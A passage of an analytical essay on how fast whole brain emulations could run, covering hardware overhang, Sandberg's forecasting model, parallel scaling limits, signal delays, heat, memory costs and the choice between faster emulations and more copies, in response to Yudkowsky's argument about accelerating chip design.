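If researchers had scanned a brain and knew how to model it before any computer could run the model at full speed, they would use the largest machine they could afford and might well accept a slow emulation. Sandberg (2014) points out in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, so a project willing to accept one could succeed earlier. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge mentioned a similar possibility for artificial intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but called it far-fetched because he expected the software to be the harder part.

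A simulation on Japan's K computer gives an idea of such a start. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Yamazaki and colleagues used 82,944 of the computer's nodes to simulate a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Each node has eight cores, so each core simulated about 100,000 neurons.

If the program had scaled perfectly, nine doublings of the hardware would have brought it to real time, with about 180 neurons still on each core. Another seven would have left close to one neuron per core. No program scales perfectly over sixteen doublings, but Yudkowsky's premise would hold for a good while. But his loop would start slowly, because engineers who think 578 times slower than living ones would need almost six centuries to do a year's work.

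### If scanning or brain modelling is the last obstacle

Computers keep improving while researchers work on other problems. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the argument that cheap hardware will lead to human-level artificial intelligence within a couple of decades, and considers what happens if the hardware is ready by then but the software isn't.

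Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises the talk in which they presented the argument. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have improved beyond what the system needs, and developers could use this "hardware overhang" to run many copies, or faster ones, almost immediately. Sandberg adds that the same could happen with brain emulations if the neuroscience takes longest.

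Yudkowsky's argument requires that the first emulations could still gain speed from more processors, and an overhang would leave them little to gain. The illustrative emulation from the running-time formula needs about a billion processors to run in real time and can never run more than 91 times faster than a brain. If hardware has become a thousand times cheaper by the time the scan is ready, the owner can buy a thousand billion processors for the former price of a billion, and the emulation would run about 83 times faster than a brain on its first day. If Moore's Law added only parallel capacity after that, it could raise the speed by at most another tenth.

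The emulated engineers in this history would still think much faster than living ones. But their speed would come from chips that other people had already designed, and the better chips they designed themselves would hardly speed them up further.

### Which obstacle is likely to fall last?

Sandberg tried to put probabilities on the order with a 2014 model. He generated 100,000 random histories. For each one, he drew a level of detail from a distribution centred on a detailed model of neurons' electrical activity, and converted it into operations per second. He then drew a budget of between a million and a billion dollars, with each order of magnitude equally likely, and a curve for the future price of computing. He fitted the curves to past data and made them eventually level off because of physical limits.

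For the other obstacles, he assumed that serious work on scanning and on interpreting the scans would start sometime in the next thirty years. He assumed that scanning would then take around ten years, but he gave the neuroscience a much wider range because nobody knows what kind of problem it will turn out to be. An emulation becomes possible when all three are ready.

Computing power came last in 56% of the successful histories, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The median date was 2064. With an older set of data on computing costs, neuroscience came last in 51% and computing power in 32%. When Sandberg assumed that computing improves at a steady exponential rate, without the faster growth seen after 2000, computing power was usually last and the median date moved to 2115. He describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the percentages mainly show how much the order depends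 on them.

The model is more useful for estimating the size of the overhang. Sandberg calculated how many real-time emulations a million dollars would buy on the day the first one became possible. When computing power came last, the number was between 0.001 and 1, because the project had spent its whole budget on one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the top quarter of results reached several billion emulations, and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶. He is unsure how seriously to take these extremes, which occur when brains turn out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late. But an overhang of a few thousand would be enough to bring the illustrative emulation close to its maximum speed.

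One result appears to contradict the 2010 argument. In the talk, early emulations had scarce hardware and late ones had an overhang. In the 2014 model, the first emulation tends to arrive later when computing power is the last requirement to be met. This is because the date of sufficient hardware was roughly fixed in the talk and only the date of the software varied, while the model also varies how much hardware is needed. If emulating a brain takes a lot of computing power, the first emulation has to wait for it. A late first emulation could therefore start with a large overhang or with none.

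Current evidence suggests that scanning or modelling will be the last obstacle, at least for emulations at the level of Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed case. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their report, identifies experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms", as the main barrier to better models. Scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Checking the results is also slow, although it is getting faster. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a Google tool that can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that rate, one cubic millimetre would take around twenty months, and a human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres.

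*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will reach the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If a detailed emulation that updates synapses only on spikes fills the memory of 62,500 H100s, that stock has enough memory for 640 such emulations. A finished scan and working model would therefore already have a considerable hardware overhang, which would grow with every year of delay. Yudkowsky's premise requires the opposite, but this result depends on the emulation being detailed enough. If the program had to update every synapse at every step, and each update took a thousand times more work, even the whole stock at full efficiency could not run one emulation in real time.

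### When there is no more hardware to buy

One objection is that if the first emulation already uses a large part of the world's computing power, its owner can't make it much faster by buying more chips. An emulation running on a tenth of all chips could get at most ten times as many, and only if everyone else gave theirs up.

The artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky described in 2013 could avoid this problem by spreading onto existing servers, but a very large emulation would have to wait for new chip factories.

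But chains of operations and latency determine the maximum speed, so waiting for hardware doesn't lower it. The illustrative emulation reaches a speed factor of 38 after six doublings of its hardware, whether those doublings take a week or twelve years. The wait may not be long either. In the forecast just mentioned, the stock of AI chips grows from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 100 million two years later. At that pace, it grows tenfold in less than three years.

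Scarce hardware helps Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on later generations of chips making the engineers faster. If plenty of hardware were for sale, a rich owner would buy all the useful hardware at the beginning, and later chips couldn't make the engineers any faster.

A tenth of the forecast stock for 2026 is 4 million chips, which would leave only 1.3 neurons for each arithmetic unit. An emulation that needs so many chips must do a great deal of computation for each neuron. Its owner could therefore speed it up only with a program that splits single neurons among many units, and the gains from splitting them might stop early.

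Distance is the other complication, because so many chips would occupy many sites, and light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If two sites that far apart had to exchange spikes for every millisecond of brain time, the emulation couldn't exceed a fifth of real-time speed. To avoid this limit, its programmers would have to divide the brain among the sites so that only connections with long delays ran between them. Later chips would help because the same capacity would fit into fewer buildings, but buying more of the old ones wouldn't.

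### A circuit for every neuron

All of this assumes general-purpose chips, on which each arithmetic unit works through many neurons in turn. Engineers could instead give each neuron its own circuit, as the analogue chip BrainScaleS-2 does on a small scale. An emulation on such hardware would start with one neuron per circuit, so adding circuits would make it faster only if several could share the work of a single neuron.

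Some chips designed for brain models are different. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 implements a million neurons on only 4,096 cores, each of which updates 256 neurons one after another. The number of cores could double eight times before every neuron had its own. Intel's Hala Point, a much larger system, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take more than 1,300 to match the brain's roughly 170 trillion synapses.

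Whether custom chips would be ready for the first emulations depends on which obstacle is overcome last. Engineers can't design a circuit for a neuron until neuroscientists know what it has to do, so if brain modelling comes last, the first emulations will probably run on existing general-purpose hardware. If scanning comes last, engineers may have had the model for years, which would have given them time to build chips for it.

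Custom chips would be most attractive if computing power came last, since ordinary machines would then be too slow or too expensive. There would also be time to develop them. Sandberg expects plenty of warning in this case, because emulations of smaller animals would work first. Nick Bostrom has also argued that the order in which the technologies arrive affects the amount of warning, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes. A project that had emulated a mouse but couldn't afford to emulate a human on ordinary chips would have a good reason to develop custom ones. It might then use up most of the available parallelism before the first human emulation ran, even though this scenario otherwise suits Yudkowsky's premise best.

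## How fast could an emulation run on fully parallel hardware?

Once an emulation has a processor for every neuron, adding processors barely speeds it up, but other improvements still can. Its top speed depends on how long a processor takes to compute a neuron's next state, how long signals take to cross the machine, and how quickly the machine can shed heat. The best-known estimates put the limit at around a million times the speed of a living brain, but they are based on components much faster than any processor's clock.

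Simulations of atoms have already reached the equivalent of one processor per neuron. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) describes a simulation of 540,000 copper atoms on up to 12,000 nodes of a supercomputer, with an average of 0.93 atoms per core. Using 15.6 times as many nodes, 12,000 instead of 768, made the simulation 9.7 times faster. At 12,000 nodes, some cores probably had two atoms while others had none. More nodes could even this out, but once no core has more than one atom, the simulation can't run faster than a core can process a single atom.

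### Hanson's estimate

Robin Hanson estimated a top speed for emulations in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), his book about a society of emulated people. He starts by comparing nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with circuit boards, where signals travel at about half the speed of light, or one million to 300 million times faster. If the machine were the size of a brain and signal delays were the only limit, this ratio would be the maximum speed factor. The lower figure matters more for a whole brain because the emulation also has to deliver signals from the fastest fibres on time.

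Hanson notes that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, while the fastest electronic circuits he cites switch in 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). He supposes that a parallel program could compute one firing in 10,000 of these switching cycles, or 15 nanoseconds. The emulation would then run about 1.3 million times faster than a brain. He considers a million-fold speedup feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough, because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles.

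Both of his times are generous. Signals in a processor have to pass through many transistors in a row during each clock cycle, so a cycle lasts much longer than 1.5 picoseconds. At 2 gigahertz, it lasts 500 picoseconds. Simulators also divide a neuron's 20-millisecond reaction into 200 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, because new spikes keep arriving. The table shows the speed factor if computing either the whole reaction or a single step takes 10,000 cycles.

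| Brain time computed in 10,000 cycles | With 1.5-picosecond cycles | With a 2-gigahertz clock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 1,300,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 6,700 | 20 |

The figure of 20 is close to the 22.7 reached by the fastest run of the cortical benchmark, which used about 8,000 clock cycles per step. Reaching Hanson's figure with 0.1-millisecond steps would require whole processors that run as fast as his fastest circuits, and software that completes each step in 50 cycles.

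Fifty clock cycles might be enough to compute one step of a simple neuron, since adding up 10,000 inputs in pairs takes only 14 rounds. But even if a 2-gigahertz chip finished a step in every cycle, the emulation would run only 200,000 times faster than a brain.

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg predicts that computing will become many orders of magnitude faster. Semiconductor and optical devices already switch in about a picosecond. He puts the limit for ordinary matter at about 10¹⁵ transitions per second, because faster transitions involve enough energy to break chemical bonds. By his estimate, current computers are about five orders of magnitude below the hard limits. Communication has much less room to improve, since signals already travel at or near the speed of light.

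### Crossing the machine

Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light crosses a device of the same width in a third of a nanosecond, which is 30 million times faster. Light takes a third of a microsecond to cross a hall 100 metres wide, so an emulation that filled the hall could run at most 30,000 times faster than a brain. In optical fibre, where light travels at about 70% of its speed in a vacuum, the maximum would be 21,000 times.

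These figures assume that programmers lay out the hall like an enlarged brain, with neighbouring neurons on neighbouring machines. If two neurons with a delay of only 0.1 milliseconds between them were placed at opposite ends of the hall, the maximum speedup would fall to 300.

Present networks take longer to deliver messages than the speed of light requires. Cremonesi and Schürmann measured a latency of 1.54 microseconds for a single message, in which time light could travel 460 metres. Better switches and processors could therefore cut the delay across a 100-metre hall to about a fifth of that latency. Reducing it further would require a smaller machine. Sandberg concludes that faster processing requires smaller systems, because light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond.

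Jeffrey Shainline, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, arrives at a higher limit for large machines in *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018). Groups of neurons in different parts of the brain synchronise their firing in rhythms, and the slowest rhythm he considers, at about 4 cycles per second, spans the whole cortex. He assumes that neurons can share a rhythm if a signal can travel between them within one cycle. By this rule, a network the size of a large data centre, with an area of 100,000 square metres, could synchronise a million times per second, which is 250,000 times faster than the brain's cortex-wide rhythm.

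A building of that area is about 316 metres wide, so by the same calculation as for the hall, it could run an emulation only about 10,000 times faster than a brain. Shainline's limit is higher because he allows a signal a full cycle, or 250 milliseconds of brain time, to cross the network. The lower limit applies here because an emulation has to reproduce the delays of individual connections.

### Smaller machines and more machines

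If the circuits for N neurons, each of width w, fill a flat square, the square is w√N wide. A signal travelling at speed v crosses it in w√N/v, so halving w halves the crossing time without changing the clock rate.

In *Optoelectronic Intelligence*, Shainline (2020) expects neurons built from optical and electronic parts to be about 0.1 millimetres across, although their input wiring would extend for millimetres. Without the wiring, 86 billion such neurons would cover a square 29 metres wide. Light would cross it in 98 nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than a signal crosses the brain in the example. If each neuron were half as wide, light would cross the square 200,000 times faster than that signal crosses the brain.

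Adding machines therefore increases the distance signals have to travel, while shrinking transistors reduces it. With twice as many machines of the same size, a hall has to be 41% wider, and signals take 41% longer to cross it. If a new generation of chips fits the same processors into half the area, signals cross them in 29% less time. So Moore's Law can still raise the top speed after extra processors have stopped helping, as long as the gains come from smaller components. But doubling the density of a flat machine raises the speed limit set by signal delays by a factor of only 1.4, whereas Yudkowsky's equation requires the speed to double. Shorter distances also don't reduce the number of sequential operations needed to compute a neuron's next state.

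Shrinking the hardware helps only up to a point. Wires have resistance and capacitance, which slow electrical signals and make it hard to connect one neuron directly to thousands of others. Light avoids this problem, but as *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) notes, its wavelength limits how small an optical neuron can be.

Wafer-scale chips are some evidence that packing processors closely makes more of them useful. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but the company Cerebras makes one 12-inch wafer into a single processor with 850,000 cores. According to *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022), most fluid simulations on ordinary clusters have stopped speeding up once each core had fewer than about 10,000 to 15,000 cells of the simulated fluid. The wafer is an exception because its cores can reach their own and their neighbours' data with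 little delay.

*Wafer-Scale Fast Fourier Transforms* (2022) tested the wafer on a calculation that needs more communication than computing. It ran a grid of 134 million points on up to 262,144 cores, or 512 points per core, and matched the speed of a supercomputer that uses tens of megawatts. The points per core aren't directly comparable with those for fluid flow, which is a different problem, but the result suggests that a core count too high to be useful in a machine that fills a hall can still be useful on one piece of silicon.

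But an emulation of a human brain wouldn't fit on one such wafer. The simplest emulation described earlier needs 1.3 petabytes, or about 10¹⁶ bits, and the wafer has 2.6 trillion transistors. Even if every transistor stored one bit, the emulation would need 4,000 wafers. Stacked a centimetre apart, they would fill a cube about 1.5 metres wide, which light crosses in 5 nanoseconds. Cooling the wafers in the middle would be harder than keeping signal delays short.

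### Heat

In *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that it is physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking it, cooling it or using reversible computing (which reduces heat by not erasing information). Neurons are less than a millionth as fast as transistors, and spikes travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He also estimated that a synaptic operation gives off about a million times the thermodynamic minimum heat for a one-bit operation.

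Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, described a fully parallel machine with about 10¹⁴ memristors (components whose resistance stores a value), one for each synapse. They would run at around a gigahertz, so the emulated brain would live through a year about every 30 seconds. He guessed it might use a megawatt. Traffic between brain regions, which he put at 100 gigabits per second in a living brain, would rise to 100 petabits per second.

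Cannell was more pessimistic in a later essay, *Brain Efficiency*. He argued that the brain, which uses about 10 watts, is already close to the thermodynamic limit for what it does, and that power rises in proportion to speed. A thousandfold speedup would take 10 kilowatts, which, spread over the surface of a brain, is roughly the power density of a graphics chip. A millionfold speedup would take 10 megawatts and make a brain-sized device hotter than the surface of the sun.

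That temperature applies only if the device loses heat by radiation, but computers lose most of their heat to a moving fluid. Heating a litre of water from freezing to boiling point takes about 420 kilojoules, so 24 litres of water per second could carry away 10 megawatts. Pumping that much through a device with a volume of about a litre would be very hard. A larger machine would have more room for pipes, and Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of his emulations' cities. But its signals would have to travel further.

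A rough calculation can combine the two limits. Let S be the speed factor and k the energy the machine uses per synaptic event, relative to the brain. The machine then gives off 10kS watts. If it is flat and can get rid of a million watts per square metre, about as much as a graphics chip, its width in metres is √(kS/100,000). Signals travelling at half the speed of light have to cross it in 10 milliseconds divided by S. The highest speed that satisfies both conditions is

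S ≈ 608,000 / k^(1/3)

| Energy per synaptic event, relative to the brain | Highest speed factor | Width | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 608,000 | 2.5 metres | 6.1 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 61,000 | 25 metres | 610 megawatts |
| 65,000 | 15,000 | 99 metres | 9.8 gigawatts |

The last row uses roughly the efficiency of Schöfmann and colleagues' chips, which used 0.013 microjoules per synaptic event. If the brain runs on 10 watts and has 100 trillion synapses, each active once every two seconds, it uses about 0.2 trillionths of a joule per event. At the chips' efficiency, electricity costs would limit the emulation's speed long before the speed of light did, since 9.8 gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The table also assumes that chips cover the whole floor. Stacking them in layers would shorten the distances but make cooling harder.

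Because of the cube root, a thousandfold gain in efficiency raises the top speed only tenfold, so the dispute over the brain's efficiency matters less than it first appears. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that Cannell's estimate of about 6,000 electronvolts for a synaptic multiplication assumes analogue hardware, and argues that the minimum for a digital multiplication of the same precision is below 0.32 electronvolts. If a machine's total energy use fell by the same ratio, about 19,000, the calculated top speed would rise 27-fold. But Cannell estimates that moving signals through the brain's wiring takes nearly as much energy as the synaptic operations, so more efficient multiplication alone might save only about half of the total.

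Shainline's proposed hardware would use less energy per signal because its superconducting detectors can register a single particle of light. The detectors must be kept at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes about a thousand watts of cooling power. But room-temperature detectors need several thousand particles per signal, so the energy saved could offset the energy used for cooling. Shainline thinks this hardware might allow brain-sized systems that run 30,000 times as fast as the brain if silicon light sources become good enough. The first complete link his group built had an efficiency of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and large systems would need about 10⁻³.

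### Memory access and missing biology

The power needed to read memory could also limit speed. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that reading every synapse value in a brain-sized network from memory 3 centimetres away takes almost 3 kilojoules. A real-time emulation that did this 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts. An emulation that reads a synapse only when a spike arrives would need much less. At one spike every two seconds, it would use 1.5 kilowatts in real time and 1.5 megawatts at a speed factor of 1,000, by the same estimate.

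Shrinking transistors doesn't solve this problem by itself, because halving the size of a chip's features quadruples its transistor density but at best doubles the density of its connections to outside memory. The alternative is to store each synapse next to the circuit that uses it, as brains do.

The speed estimates also depend on which parts of a neuron an emulation has to compute. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan for emulating human brains, the researcher davidad argues that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse much further than across a synapse. The processes behind fast thought must therefore be electrical, except at the synapses. But the proteins that control those electrical processes come in many types with different response times, and davidad is about 70% confident that they will be an obstacle to emulation.

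If some of them act so quickly that an emulation needs shorter time steps, its top speed falls in proportion. With steps of 0.01 milliseconds, the figures of 6,700 and 20 in the first table would become 670 and 2.

Emulating slower processes would make the machine larger but wouldn't require shorter steps. In the same discussion, Sandberg suggests that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may do a lot of computation, but slowly, so emulating them might take a lot of memory and less computing. If that memory doubled the area of a flat machine, signals would take 41% longer to cross it, and the speed limit set by signal delays would fall by 29%.

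## Would extra capacity go to faster emulations or to more of them?

If chips keep gaining parallel capacity and little else, emulations might not speed up, for either a technical or an economic reason. The technical reason is that a single emulation may have reached its serial floor, so it can't use the added processors. The economic reason is that its owner may prefer to run another copy on them, even if they could speed up the first.

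The outcome would look much the same whether the serial floor limited speed or owners preferred more copies, because the number of emulations would grow each year without any of them running faster. But an owner limited by the serial floor couldn't buy more speed by adding processors, while one who preferred copies could switch to faster emulations at any time. Yudkowsky's loop might therefore still work despite the economic objection, provided that the people who design chips were among those willing to pay for speed.

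### What speed costs

Hanson argues that speed should be cheap. According to *Scales*, the cost of running an emulation should be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because brains are parallel. An emulation that thinks twice as fast would cost about twice as much per calendar hour but about the same per hour of thought. Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which this holds, and he thinks it could be around a million times human speed. Above it, each extra 1% of speed costs more than 1%, and the cost rises without limit as the emulation approaches the fastest speed the hardware allows.

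The running-time formula gives a curve of the same shape. In the illustrative emulation, each second of brain time has 0.011 seconds of serial time, and at real time the parallel work takes the other 0.989 seconds. If P is the number of processors, as a multiple of the number needed for real time, then a speed factor of S requires

P = 0.989·S / (1 − 0.011·S)

Dividing P by S gives the processor cost of a year of thought.

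| Speed factor | Processors (real time = 1) | Processor cost per year of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.27 |
| 45 | 88 | 1.96 |
| 80 | 659 | 8.2 |

A year of thought takes 11% more processor time at ten times real time than at real time. At a speed factor of 45, an extra 1% of speed takes about 2% more processors, and at 80 it takes about 8% more. The range in which speed adds little processor time probably ends somewhere between 10 and 20, far below Hanson's million, though the exact cutoff is partly a matter of taste. An owner who declines to go faster at a speed factor of 5 is making an economic choice, but at 90 the emulation can hardly go any faster.

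### Faster clocks and more processors

A commenter in the online discussion of Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* expected speed to cost much more than this. Processors become less efficient as they run faster, which is why people sometimes slow them down to save power, so running one emulation a thousand times faster would cost far more than a thousand times as much. The commenter thought only a few tasks would justify the expense, and compared them to high-frequency trading, where firms pay for custom chips and chains of microwave towers to save a millisecond.

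Raising the clock speed usually requires a higher voltage, which increases the energy used per operation. Power rises in proportion to the clock speed and to the square of the voltage, so doubling both would multiply power by eight and energy per operation by four. But adding a second processor at the old clock speed only doubles the power and leaves the energy per operation unchanged. The other party to the discussion made this point, replying that the argument for speed would still work if every processor in the world had the same fixed clock speed.

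The reply holds until the emulation nears its serial floor, where the extra energy needed for faster clocks becomes an obstacle. Even before that point, a fast emulation uses somewhat more energy, because its processors draw some power while they wait for one another and have to be close together, which makes them harder to cool.

The same distinction applies to the reversible hardware that Hanson expects emulations to use. He predicts that they will spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. A simple model explains why. Running such hardware slowly saves energy but spreads the rent over fewer operations. If the energy per operation is proportional to the clock frequency f, the cost of an operation is

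H/f + E·f

where H is the rent and E sets the price of energy and cooling. This is lowest when the two terms are equal. Doubling the clock speed from there makes each operation 25% more expensive, whereas doubling the number of processors adds nothing to the cost per operation.

### Memory makes copies more expensive

The case for speed is stronger when the owner also has to pay for memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains this with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same memory to store her brain. A second copy of Ben would need a second brain's worth of memory.

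Grace was explaining Hanson's estimate of the *slowest* speed at which anyone would run an emulation. Halving the speed nearly halves the cost until memory becomes the main expense, after which slowing down saves little. Hanson used the costs of computing and memory at the time to estimate that this point lies between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. At the middle estimate, an emulation would experience about one year over the age of the universe.

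These figures imply that memory costs almost nothing compared with the processors for a real-time emulation. The earlier estimates for Nvidia's H100 chips are very different. To run in real time, an emulation with simple neurons needs 16,000 chips for its memory but only 390 for its operations, so the two requirements match only when it runs about 41 times faster than a brain. With detailed neurons and every synapse updated at every step, they match at 0.18 to 0.30 times real time. The kind of memory may explain part of the gap. Grace mentions the price of hard disks, which might be good enough for an extremely slow emulation, but a real-time one needs its synapses in fast memory.

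The effect on the choice of speed can be calculated for the illustrative emulation. Let m be the cost of one emulation's memory, as a multiple of the cost of the processors it needs for real time. A year of thought then costs

0.989/(1 − 0.011·S) + m/S

The processor term rises with speed and the memory term falls, so the total cost is lowest at an intermediate speed. That speed is about 3 times a brain's if m is 0.1, about 9 times if m is 1, and about 23 times if m is 10. If m is 1, a year of thought would cost 40% less at the intermediate speed than at real time, so even an owner in no hurry should run the emulation that fast.

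Grace assumed that the costs of memory and computing would keep falling at similar rates. But between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, processing power grew 78 times as much as memory did. If processors keep getting cheaper faster than memory, m will rise, and later owners will have more reason to choose speed over copies.

### Processors for sixteen emulations

Suppose an owner has a job that takes sixteen years of thought and enough processors to run sixteen illustrative emulations in real time. The owner can give all the processors to one emulation or run sixteen copies. The single emulation would run at a speed factor of 16 if scaling were perfect, but the formula gives 13.7.

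| | One emulation, perfect scaling | One emulation, by the formula | Sixteen copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed factor | 16 | 13.7 | 1 each |
| Years of thought per calendar year | 16 | 13.7 | 16 |
| Time to finish if the work divides evenly | 12 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Time to finish if every step depends on the last | 12 months | 14 months | 16 years |
| Memory | 1 brain | 1 brain | 16 brains |

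Together, the copies do 17% more thinking than the single emulation, so they finish two months sooner if the work divides evenly. If every step depends on the one before, only one of the sixteen copies can work at a time.

Most jobs are partly sequential. If a share q of the work is sequential, the copies need 1 + 15q years, which is Amdahl's law applied to a project instead of a program. The single emulation needs about 1.17 years whatever q is, so it finishes first if q is more than 1.1%, which is only about nine weeks out of sixteen years of work. The calculation leaves out the time the copies would spend dividing up the job and explaining their results to one another.

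The single emulation may also be cheaper. If m is above about 0.18, it saves more on memory than it loses in processor time to imperfect scaling. The saving could be very large when memory and processors are sold together. In the simple-neuron case, holding sixteen copies would take 256,000 H100s, while one emulation running sixteen times faster might fit on the same 16,000 chips as a real-time one, assuming the chips work at full efficiency. If they achieved 1% of their theoretical maximum, as CerebroSim did, the owner would have to buy so many chips for processing that those chips would already have enough memory for the copies.

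The owner can also switch between running one fast emulation and running many copies. Suppose the first half of a job is sequential. One emulation could do that half at full speed in seven months, and then sixteen copies of it could finish the rest in six. The copies would all remember the first half, so none would need briefing. Hanson expects training to work this way, with one emulation learning a job and many copies then doing it. He thinks short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", would do most of the work in a society of emulations. They would start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by the end of it. They would cost a half or a third as much as usual, but would have little chance to learn from their work.

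### Which work rewards speed?

Projects have a longest chain of dependent steps too, which Sandberg calls the critical path. Adding workers doesn't shorten it, but a faster worker can finish it sooner, unless it includes waiting for outside events. Proving a theorem from a series of lemmas is a fairly clear example of work that benefits from a faster emulation, while marking a thousand exam papers benefits from more copies.

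Speed can be very valuable when there is a deadline or a race to finish first. A weather forecast is useful if it can be calculated within hours, but useless if it takes years. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, a small lead may be worth more than all the rest of the work. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage in share trading is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He says people would normally buy speed until the cost of a further gain outweighed the benefit, but that in such a race it can be rational to go well past that point. Most work is less urgent. For example, finishing next month's accounts today has little value.

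Speed also reduces the need for coordination. Instead of giving two closely connected tasks to two people who have to keep talking, a company could give both to one person who thinks twice as fast. That person would probably be less well suited to one of the tasks and would lose some time switching between them. Hanson expects the benefit to outweigh these losses for managers and programmers, and suggests that a very fast individual might spend a subjective lifetime writing a single software system.

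More copies are better than faster ones for work that has to wait for physical processes. An emulation running sixteen times faster than a brain would wait sixteen subjective weeks for an experiment that takes a calendar week. Its owner could pause it and lend out the processors, but the paused emulation would still take up memory. Large machines also respond slowly to commands, no matter how fast their operator thinks. More copies are also better for some software testing, because more testers find rare faults sooner. A faster tester helps only if the software being tested runs faster too.

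Other people can also be the bottleneck. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected that running much faster wouldn't be worth the hardware for the first emulations, because most of their co-workers would be living people and the physical processes they managed would be set up for human reaction times. He expected higher speeds to become more economical once whole communities of emulations had agreed on them.

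But a faster community also has to fit in a smaller space. Hanson estimates that two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay. At a million times human speed, the limit is 15 metres. The futurist Keith Henson accepted a longer delay, of two subjective seconds, and imagined cultures of some 30 million emulations in spheres with a radius of 300 metres, sunk in the ocean for cooling. He expected sexual competition to push everyone to the highest possible speed, since people find quick minds attractive. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson replies that running a million times faster should cost a million times more. Emulations might not be able to afford it, just as most people today don't spend like billionaires, even if doing so might make them more attractive.

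### One fast manager for sixty-four teams

In a talk on emulations, Hanson described a company with 256 workers in teams of four. The 64 teams each have a manager, and an ordinary hierarchy would need 21 more managers above them, in three layers. Hanson replaced those 21 with one person running 21 times faster. The company uses the same amount of processing power either way, but in his version one person makes all the decisions above team level.

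Hanson has suggested that team managers speed up temporarily to talk to the boss, because meetings would otherwise go at the pace of the slower person. If the boss saw each of the 64 managers for a subjective hour, all the meetings would take about three calendar hours, and each team would be without its manager for less than three minutes.

One reader asked why only the boss should be fast. The company could instead have 16 workers, 4 team managers and one boss, all running at 16 times human speed. They would do the same work with slightly less processing power (336 units instead of 341) and would need memory for 21 brains instead of 321. Another reader added that the difficulty of coordinating a team tends to grow faster than the team itself, which also favours a few fast workers over many slow ones.

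The defenders of Hanson's example replied that faster emulations have to be closer together to talk comfortably, so they need more expensive sites. They added that the 256 workers might have different skills, like translators who each know one language, and that most tasks are due at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much earlier.

The reply about skills is weaker than it looks, because the company could run sixteen translators at a time, each at sixteen times human speed, and keep the other 240 in cheap storage until their turn. This would work unless the translators had to consult one another while working. The reply about sites could matter more, but only if workers often needed to talk to people far away, and the reader who raised the objection pointed out that they could slow down for those conversations. So the objection seems right for work that doesn't depend on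 slow machines or living people, as long as memory is a large part of the cost. Hanson's company makes most sense where memory is cheap and the workers have to keep pace with such machines or people.

### What Hanson expects to happen

Extra capacity could also go to larger brains or ordinary software. A participant in the discussion of *The Duplicator* suggested that a few fast emulations would soon work out how to enlarge their own brains, which would let them use more processors even after their speed had stopped rising. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for more than small adjustments. If he is right, larger brains won't use much of the capacity. Some of it would go to ordinary software, since in *Variations*, another chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects parallel computing to keep getting cheaper faster than serial computing and emulations to use more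 parallel tools as a result.

*Variations* also forecasts that the first emulations would run at about human speed, and that before long most would run at a common speed of around 1,000 times that, give or take a factor of four. After that, the typical speed may slowly fall, even as computing keeps getting cheaper, because signals would take longer to cross growing cities. Meanwhile, the population of emulations, weighted by speed, would grow faster than the economy. So after the early jump in speed, nearly all the new capacity that goes to emulations would support more of them.

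This is the clearest form of the economic objection. Hanson's emulations could run faster, since 1,000 is far below the speed at which he expects thought to become expensive, but most choose not to. The forecast rests on a long chain of assumptions about competition, wages and cities, so the figure of 1,000 is at best a rough guess. It also requires hardware with a much higher speed ceiling than the illustrative emulation's 91. With a ceiling that low, owners would be unable to buy more speed and would turn to copies long before the size of cities mattered.

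## Would faster researchers still build faster chips ever sooner?

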